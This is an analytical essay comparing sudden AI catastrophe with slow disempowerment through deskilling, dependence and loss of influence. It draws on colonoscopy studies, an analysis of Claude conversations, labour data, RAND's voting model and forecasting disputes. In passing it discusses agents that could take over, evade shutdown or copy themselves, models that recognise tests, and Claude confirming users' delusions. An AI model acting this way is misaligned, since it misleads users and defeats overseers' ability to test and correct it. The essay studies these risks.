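Many proposals for preventing a sudden catastrophe depend on close supervision of a few companies. This is practical while only a few developers can build the most capable models, and inspectors can examine five companies far more thoroughly than five hundred. Resilience researchers usually recommend a dispersed structure instead. Lawrence and colleagues want policymakers to encourage diversity, experimentation and redundancy, and in some places to reduce connections or add buffers so that failures don't spread.

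Whether it is safer to have few AI developers or many depends on how the harm spreads. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance per year of releasing a model that goes badly wrong. If one such model is enough to cause a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 5% with five developers and about 40% with fifty, so having fewer is much safer. But if a bad model harms only its own users, and the developers are equally popular, each failure affects a fifth of the population with five developers and a fiftieth with fifty. The average harm per year is the same, but failures so large that nobody is left able to help are much rarer with fifty.

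The risk of an escaped agent is a reason to have few developers, but the risk of a faulty crop forecast is a reason to have many, so a single policy for "AI" will get one of them wrong. Strict licences for the most capable models could coexist with a wide choice of simpler forecasting tools, provided compliance costs did not drive the makers of those tools out of business. Essential services might also have to keep products from more than one supplier, though two products built on the same underlying model would give little protection.

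Supervising a few companies may not remain sufficient. The text of *California SB 53* (ETO AGORA, 2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require further legislation. As more developers become able to build a dangerous model, preventing every shock gets harder, and being able to withstand one becomes more valuable.

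Emergency controls create another conflict. A government that could switch off a model everywhere at once would have a powerful defence against a misbehaving agent. But if hospitals, banks and water authorities all depended on the model, switching it off could itself cause a collapse. An attacker who gained access to the switch, or an official who used it by mistake, could do the same damage. People will also be less willing to turn the model off as society comes to rely on it more.

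### Remedies that serve both framings

Both groups should welcome one remedy for the last problem, which is to keep enough people in the region who can run the pumps by hand. The authority can then disconnect a suspicious agent at once and lose only a day's efficiency. Without those people, disconnecting the agent would put the summer's crop at risk, so the authority may well leave it connected. Redundancy makes oversight credible, so AI safety researchers have a reason to care about it even if they never expect a drought. An agent that can foresee being switched off also has less to gain from attempting a takeover, so redundancy might reduce the chance of a shock as well as a collapse.

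Stronger infrastructure helps similarly. A power grid divided into sections that can run separately is harder for an attacker to bring down and recovers faster from a storm. Spare hospital beds help in a pandemic whether it began in a market or a laboratory. Competent, trusted public institutions can both investigate a rogue AI system and persuade people to obey a rationing order. These measures are worth funding under a wide range of views about AI, though they are rarely the cheapest way to deal with any single danger. For example, training people to examine an AI system's goals does far more against a patient, deceptive agent than adding hospital beds would.

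Some AI safety researchers already work on resilience. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi, Hilary Greaves and colleagues, argues that controlling who develops and obtains AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that societies should also learn to live more safely with the AI that spreads. It groups measures by whether they avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the damage. In the irrigated region, the authority could limit who may send commands to the pumps, fit valves that reject dangerous commands and store grain in case both fail. These three measures correspond roughly to the chances of a shock, of collapse and of lasting collapse. Because adaptation takes time, this approach is strongest when a dangerous ability appears first in a few closely watched systems and spreads only later.

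Kasirzadeh proposes governing AI in tiers, so that work on decisive and accumulative risks can go on together. For the region, this could mean that national inspectors examine the company that makes the agent, while the water authority keeps count of its operators, tanks and crop varieties. A third body would read both sets of reports and look for dangerous combinations, such as a more capable agent arriving the same year the last operator retires.

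Banking regulation offers a partial precedent. Lawrence and colleagues point to the stricter rules that governments have introduced for financial institutions whose failure would endanger others. A regulator could likewise set stricter requirements for AI suppliers as more essential services come to depend on them, even if their models have only modest abilities. It would first need to know which services depend on which models, and a water authority that buys its software through several contractors may not know this itself.

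## Measuring slow loss so far

If AI is gradually weakening societies, some of the loss should already be measurable. Researchers have started to look for it, but they have measured different things, and evidence of one does not establish the others.

In the irrigated region, *use* is the share of farms that run the scheduling software. *Dependence* is how much stops working when the software fails. If every farm uses the software, the region might deliver 90% of its water during a week-long failure, or 20%. *Loss of ability* means that people can no longer do something they once could, such as running the pumps by hand. A region can become dependent without losing any ability if it installs pumps that nobody could ever have run by hand. *Loss of influence* means that residents have less say over where the water goes, which could happen even if the operators kept all their skills.

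### Use and dependence

Many surveys measure AI use. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. None of these figures measures how much work would stop if the tools disappeared.

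Outages give some idea of the loss so far. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to a large part of the internet, disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, the AI search service Perplexity and online banking at Lloyds in Britain. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (Amazon Web Services, 2025) traced the fault to automated programs that fell out of sync while updating the same address records and left the record for a major database empty. The software could not repair the record, so engineers did it by hand. The database came back within about three hours, but related faults lasted into the afternoon, US Pacific time.

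Unrelated services failed together because they shared a supplier, which is good evidence of cascading dependence. The outage does not show that AI has made the problem worse, because the fault was in a cloud service and one outage is not enough to establish a trend. To find a trend, researchers would need comparable outages from different years, or drills in which an organisation switches off a service and records what still works.

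### Doctors without their software

The best-known evidence of lost ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The 19 doctors averaged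 almost 28 years' experience.

But Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have missed more adenomas, or the new patients may have had fewer. When the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. They had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, and Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that this could matter a great deal. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as would happen if their rates had been unusually high by chance in the three months beforehand.

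The study also suggests that lost skill was not the only factor. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found before they had AI. Either the software did little to help these doctors, their patients had changed, or routine use had made the doctors less attentive even when the software was running.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), raised the possibility that the doctors had only changed their habits. Doctors used to seeing growths marked on the screen may search less carefully when the marks are absent. This would be just as bad for patients, but a habit is probably easier to correct than a lost skill.

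A Norwegian trial has since looked for the same effect and not found it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

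| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times their odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but is consistent with a smaller one.

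The trial is not an exact replication, because it used a different AI system and a different measure, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. It had no group of doctors who never used AI, so a general improvement over the years could have hidden some loss of skill. One researcher, Yuichi Mori, worked on both studies. There is even less evidence from the rest of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, identified direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

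### A million and a half conversations

A different kind of loss could happen when people let a chatbot tell them what is true or what to do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

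They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might persuade them that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking jobs above nature when they otherwise would not. Or it might write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

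Since a transcript rarely shows a person's values, the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is a conversation's potential to lead to one of these outcomes. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

| What the conversation could distort | Rated moderate if | Rated severe if | Share rated severe |
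|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude supports questionable beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 0.01% to 0.076% |
| Actions | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in several areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% |

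In one group of severe cases, Claude repeatedly agreed with users who believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. In another pattern, users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic interest, sent them, and came back for the next message. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

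The model's ratings are fairly rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but this counts a "severe" that a person would have called "moderate" as agreement. Errors matter more when the thing being counted is rare, as with false alarms in the lake records. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, about 50 of every 76 such ratings would be mistakes.

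To see whether potential harm was growing, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the rise, because the rate also went up within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started giving ratings. The mix of rated conversations may also have changed because, as models get better at basic tasks, people have fewer simple failures to complain about, and personal conversations make up more of those they rate. The increase roughly coincided with new Claude models, but the researchers do not attribute it to any single cause.

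Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of every kind. Their approval depended on whether they noticed a problem. Conversations in which users had evidently adopted false beliefs also got better ratings than average, but those in which users had acted against their own values got much worse ones, and users often expressed regret. These ratings matter because companies use such feedback to train models. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

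### Why potential is not harm

Sharma and colleagues compare disempowerment potential to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. A doctor could do real harm, but most patients benefit. Similarly, someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may send it and be glad, rewrite it, or never send it.

The researchers did look for signs that harm had occurred, and found that users had adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they seemed to regret in 0.018%. They regard these figures as a lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. The figures may also include people who would have believed or done the same things without Claude.

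Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so their rates cannot be converted into a number of people. If each user has 300 conversations a year and the severe cases of distorted beliefs are spread evenly, about one user in five will have at least one such conversation in a year (1 − 0.99924³⁰⁰ ≈ 20%). If the same few people have them every time they use Claude, only about one user in 1,300 is affected. The first case calls for a general change in how Claude behaves, and the second for better help for a small number of people in crisis.

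Effects on individuals don't by themselves show what is happening to society. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a country's voters could all think for themselves and still have no influence over a government that does not need them. The study does suggest one way individual effects could reach institutions. People who work with AI may outcompete those who don't, and if their work reflects the AI's values more than their own, institutions could drift before AI replaces anyone. This is still a hypothesis, and the conversations it examined were not a sample of work that steers institutions.

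### Jobs and labour's share of income

Employment is closer to the kind of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because people have bargaining power when institutions need their work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to less exposed ones, after the researchers allowed for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it, and they persisted when the researchers excluded technology firms. Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that the group updated its research in August 2026.

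A relative fall of 16% could occur even if the number of exposed jobs stayed level, as long as other jobs grew by 19%.

Unemployment figures are more reassuring. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

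Both results can be true. A graduate who would have become a programmer may be working in a shop instead, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. This would be a loss for the graduate, and it could weaken the profession later by leaving it with fewer experienced programmers. It is not yet evidence that employers can do without young people in general.

*Labour share* is the part of the value businesses produce that goes to workers in pay and benefits. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* release for the third quarter of 2025 put it at 53.8% for businesses outside farming, the lowest since records began in 1947. It had been above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century, and most of the decline came before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. AI may be adding to the decline, but we can't tell by how much from the overall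 figure.

The labour share can also fall while pay stays stable, as in relative disempowerment. If automation doubles a region's production from 100 to 200 while total wages stay at 60, labour's share falls from 60% to 30%.

### Erosion, ordinary change and gains

The Polish colonoscopy result is the most direct sign of erosion, because it concerns what people can do without the technology. The Norwegian trial casts doubt on whether the loss is general. The conversations in which users acted on delusions or regretted what they had done are evidence of harm to some individuals. They don't show a decline in society, because nobody has a comparable count of how often people followed bad advice from friends, astrologers or websites before chatbots existed.

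Wider adoption, weaker hiring of young people in some occupations and a lower labour share are compatible with ordinary technological change. Earlier technologies also spread quickly, eliminated jobs and made skills obsolete. Sharma and colleagues note that losing the ability to navigate by the stars does not disempower someone who has satellite navigation. Losing a skill is worrying when people need it to judge what a machine is doing or to take over when it stops.

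Colonoscopy also provides good evidence of gains from AI. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. However, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another 2026 review, reports that many of the extra adenomas are tiny and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI assistance reduces colorectal cancer or deaths from it.

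Gains like these can outweigh a loss of skill on average and still leave people more exposed to an AI failure. As a worst case, suppose that AI raises detection from 36.7% to 44.7%, but that doctors who are used to it find only 30.7% when it is off, a drop as large as the Polish one. If the software works on 95% of days, average detection is 44%. It would need to work on only about 43% of days to match the original 36.7%. But if one supplier's failure switches it off in every hospital at once, detection across the whole country falls to 30.7% that day, 6 points lower than it would have been without AI.

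### Indicators of influence

None of these studies directly measures how much influence people have over their institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, proposes indicators for this. For the economy, it suggests tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. For culture, it suggests measuring how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI and how common close relationships with AI are. Its proposed indicators for the state are the complexity of laws, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security, and how far democratic processes still affect outcomes.

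Some of these would be hard to interpret. National accounts record income from AI as income of the companies that own it, so measuring AI's share would require new rules for attributing profits to it. Laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI. AI could write most of a country's songs while people still choose freely which ones to hear. The last indicator comes closest to measuring what matters, and the data centre votes of November 2026 suggest that voters can still get their way, at least on that issue. But nobody has combined the indicators into a regular series, and yearly figures would take decades to become useful for ecologists' early-warning methods.

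Moon and Boudreaux, of the American policy research organisation RAND, take a more mathematical approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). They use *social choice theory*, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a decision whenever they agree. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

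Suppose the water authority has a five-seat board that decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal winning coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. AI systems then take over the seats one by one.

| AI seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

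The first AI seat eliminates six of the ten all-human coalitions, although people still hold four-fifths of the seats. With two AI seats, the three human members can decide any vote if they all agree, but if one of them sides with the AI members, the AI members win. With three AI seats, people can no longer decide anything by themselves, and the AI members can pass a measure that both humans oppose.

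Moon and Boudreaux call the arrival of AI members *AI enfranchisement*. Throughout the table there are ten minimal coalitions of three, so the change shows only in their composition. *Human disenfranchisement*, in which people lose their seats, changes their number and size. If the board shrinks from five people to three, the minimal coalitions fall from ten groups of three to three groups of two. If it shrinks to one director, that director decides everything as the only minimal coalition.

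That is an example of the model's end state of lost agency, in which one minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The director could be a person, so the end state includes dictatorship as well as rule by machines. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives much the same reasons as Christiano for why an end state with AI in charge would be hard to leave, and adds that people might no longer have the skills to take back control. A loss of ability could therefore make a loss of influence harder to reverse.

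### What the count leaves out

Counting seats does not show whom the AI members serve. Two AI members that faithfully represent the region's smallholders might give people more influence than two officials did. It also does not show that three AI members running the same model will probably vote the same way.

It also misses the third route in the RAND model, *agenda control*, in which AI influences the options that people vote on. Suppose all five board members are human and have to choose between raising water prices, rationing water and building a reservoir. Their preferences are:

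- Two members prefer prices, then rationing, then the reservoir.
- Two prefer rationing, then the reservoir, then prices.
- One prefers the reservoir, then prices, then rationing.

In votes between two options at a time, prices beat rationing by three to two, rationing beats the reservoir by four to one, and the reservoir beats prices by three to two. The option that enters last therefore wins. If the board first votes between prices and rationing, prices win and then lose to the reservoir. If it starts with rationing and the reservoir, it ends up with higher prices, and if it starts with prices and the reservoir, it ends up with rationing. Software that sets the order of the votes can choose the result, even though all ten minimal coalitions still consist only of humans. It could gain even more control by leaving options out, since the members might never learn about them.

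AI can also steer the votes themselves by giving advice. If each of the five members independently follows the software's recommendation nine times out of ten, a majority follows it more than 99% of the time. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how such reliance might grow:

next reliance = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance)

Reliance here is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, which the person is free to ignore in every round. It fades at rate δ and grows at rate η, which is higher when the adviser's messages are flattering or engaging. With η at 0.05 and δ at 0.02, someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice 37% of the time after ten rounds and eventually about 71% of the time.

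Oberman did not fit this theoretical model to data, but it shows why a short test might miss the problem. In one example, an adviser rewarded for approval does best by never building up reliance if sessions last fifteen rounds, but by building it up if they last sixteen. Users' thumbs up are this kind of reward, although the conversation study cannot show whether they have led Claude to build up reliance.

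Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system is responsible for. These measures would capture some of what a count of seats misses, but they need careful interpretation. If a board overrides only 1% of recommendations, its members may have stopped evaluating them, or the recommendations may be very good. The authority could check by adding a few recommendations with known faults and counting how many the members catch, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons.

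## What evidence would favour one framing over the other

Better measurements can favour one framing only where the two make different predictions, and on many points they don't. The two dangers can also occur together, so proof that one is real is not evidence against the other. For example, a misaligned agent could stop the pumps in a region whose last trained operator retired years ago. The framings conflict over which danger is more likely to cause the worst outcomes, which will come first, and where additional effort should go.

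Measurement cannot settle all of this disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about arguments over AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, classifies their premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. Whether people regain a skill after losing their software is a factual question, and whether lost skills make collapse more likely is a causal one. But whether a rich society in which people decide nothing counts as a catastrophe depends on definitions and values.

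How to divide effort between the two risks also depends on how much that effort would reduce each one. Suppose sudden catastrophe has a 10% chance and slow collapse has a 5% chance. If another million dollars would lower the risk of sudden catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points and the risk of slow collapse by 0.03, the money should go to slow collapse, even though it is less likely.

### How the time horizon can reverse the ranking

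Suppose sudden catastrophe has a constant 1% chance each year, and the yearly chance of collapse through slow erosion starts at 0.1% and grows by 15% a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The total chance over a period is one minus the chance of getting through every year. For sudden catastrophe over thirty years, that is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

| Period | Sudden catastrophe | Collapse through erosion |
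|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 2% |
| 20 years | 18% | 10% |
| 30 years | 26% | 36% |

Sudden catastrophe is about five times as likely as erosion over ten years, but erosion is the greater danger over thirty, even though its yearly chance doesn't pass 1% until the eighteenth year. Two people could therefore accept every number in the table and still disagree about which danger is bigger, if one is planning for ten years and the other for thirty. The chance of a sudden catastrophe might also grow as AI becomes more capable, in which case erosion might never become the greater danger.

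A distant danger can still be worth working on now. If an early programme slowed the growth of the erosion risk from 15% to 10% a year, the thirty-year risk would fall from 36% to about 15%. The ten-year risk would only fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, so anyone who judged the programme after a decade would see almost no benefit. If the work were postponed, as Davidson suggests, and began ten years later, the thirty-year risk would be about 22%, roughly 7 percentage points higher than with an early start. The delay could still be worthwhile if people learned enough in the meantime to do the work much better.

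### Five possible tests

An observation favours one framing if it is more likely when that framing is right than when the other is. The table proposes five such observations. Nobody has run any of these tests on a whole society, though the colonoscopy studies, the analysis of Claude conversations and RAND's model provide parts of the method.

| What to observe | Result that favours slow degradation | Result that favours sudden catastrophe | Result that settles nothing |
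|---|---|---|---|
| Human influence as models become better aligned | It keeps falling | It stabilises or recovers | It falls while alignment gets worse |
| Skills and services after people withdraw AI | They stay impaired for months | They recover within days or weeks | Backup software takes over, so nobody's skill is tested |
| Damage from shocks of equal size | It grows over the years | It stays level or shrinks | Losses in money rise only as fast as the economy |
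| Harmful autonomous behaviour as capability grows | It becomes rarer in real use | It becomes more frequent or more serious | It becomes rarer only in tests |
| What institutions do about a harmful dependence | They try to reverse it and fail | They reverse it soon after noticing it | They never notice it |

Some of these results count against one framing without directly supporting the other. If the region's operators regain their skills within a week, slow erosion looks less dangerous. That strengthens the case for spending the next dollar on preventing sudden catastrophe, even though it is not evidence about misaligned agents.

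The main confounder in measuring human influence is the concentration of power that Davidson expects, in which most people lose influence to a few others, not to AI. Researchers would have to track the most powerful people separately from everyone else, because only a decline in both groups would show that people as a whole were losing influence.

The water authority could test whether skills recover by switching off its scheduling software for a month in ten of the region's forty districts and measuring weekly deliveries. If deliveries fell to 60% of normal and were back at 95% by the second week, the operators had only been out of practice. If deliveries were still at 60% after a month, the ability had probably gone. The main confounder is that districts that volunteered would probably be the ones that had kept their operators, so the authority could choose the districts at random. It would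 also have to repeat the drill every few years, since a region that passes in 2027 might fail in 2035.

Comparing shocks over time is hard because the amount at stake changes. Suppose an outage costs $1 billion when digital services are worth $100 billion a year, and a similar outage ten years later costs $1.5 billion when they are worth $200 billion. The loss has grown by half, but as a share of the services' annual value it has fallen from 1% to 0.75%. Researchers could measure the share of services lost and the days to recovery instead of money. They would also need data on many medium-sized shocks, because a single event like the Suez blockage can dominate an average.

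Some models recognise when they are being tested, which weakens the evidence from tests of autonomous behaviour. Suppose falling rates of misbehaviour are 80% likely if newer models really are safer, and 70% likely if they have only become better at spotting tests. Someone who started with even odds should then be only 53% confident that the newer models are safer. Counts of incidents in real use avoid much of this problem, but they have to be divided by the number of tasks. If incidents rise from 10 to 50 while tasks rise from one million to ten million, the rate of incidents per task has halved.

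An institution that cannot end a dependence can look just like one that has chosen to keep it. A water authority that still uses the same supplier after ten years may be trapped or satisfied. Jedlička expects both organised resistance and path dependence, in which early choices make it harder to change course later, to shape how AI spreads. Researchers could learn which is stronger by following institutions that have publicly promised to reduce a dependence, such as an authority that announces in 2027 that it will have a second supplier by 2030. They should choose the cases when the promises are made, because successes are easier to find afterwards than failures.

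### The dispute over pace

All five tests would take years, and people disagree about how many years they have. On 10 November 2026, two groups published very different views on that question.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

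Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate from this that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. However, METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the total were 1.3, AI's contribution would be well below 1.7 even if AI caused all of the acceleration.

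The group's forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding, an easier milestone, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed and they felt somewhat more confident. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer for November.

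Other methods gave them dates between early 2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. These methods overlap, which makes their agreement less reassuring. One extrapolates Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated, and another keeps only those runs of their earlier model that match METR's estimate. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors, but doubt any would overturn the main conclusions. They have not established why their earlier model was so far off.

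In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. If AI discovers drugs faster, for example, patients still have to wait years for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such delays as fixed, and ask whether trials could be faster and still safe. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the underlying view earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they call even electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, despite their enormous effects.

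Much of this is compatible with the faster forecast, since AI could surpass every researcher at one company in 2027 while hospitals take twenty years to reorganise. The main disagreement is whether AI research has its own bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate such research, but they see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the exercise with newer models. If reviewers began to accept the papers, that would be strong evidence for the faster forecast.

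Slow institutions offer more protection against gradual erosion than against a misaligned agent. Erosion happens through adoption, so a water authority that takes twenty years to automate also loses its operators slowly. A misaligned agent can act before society has widely adopted it. In the AISI incident, agents acted against outsiders during an exercise run by a single institute. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore be right about the economy even if a sudden catastrophe were close. They favour a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected.

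Short timelines strengthen the case for working on sudden catastrophe first. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, a ten-year programme to train pump operators will be too late to help, while better security at AI companies could help within months. This reasoning doesn't require certainty about an early date. Suppose a security project would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if such AI arrives in 2027, but by only 0.2 points if it arrives in 2040. A resilience project would cut it by 0.1 points if the date is 2027 and 0.6 points if it is 2040. The security project is the better choice for anyone who gives the early date more than about a 31% chance.

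None of this refutes slow erosion. The forecast may be wrong, or people may get through 2027 safely and then go on losing skills and influence. Faster progress could also compress the erosion, since people in a region that replaces its operators over three years have less time to notice the loss than if the change took twenty. Lifland and colleagues themselves want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Both would need governments that can negotiate, inspect and enforce, and people worried about slow decline fear losing these abilities, among others.

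### What happened when the two sides talked

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the result of an "adversarial collaboration" that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk, to see whether long discussion would narrow the gap. The eleven sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community.

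Sceptics and concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received since GPT-4's release.

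Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between their views. It is also not unusual for such discussions to leave beliefs unchanged. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave complicated answers.

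The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

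Some evidence could greatly change one side's estimate of the risk without changing the other's. If most experts accepted a theoretical solution to alignment, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 2%, and the median sceptic would not change theirs. If AI interfered in a democratic election on its own initiative, the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.5%. Participants also disagreed about whether some evidence should raise or lower their estimates. If world output grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten would consider catastrophe more likely, eight would consider it less likely, and four would not change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

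The time horizon explained much more of the disagreement. Participants estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. These are the medians:

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
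| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

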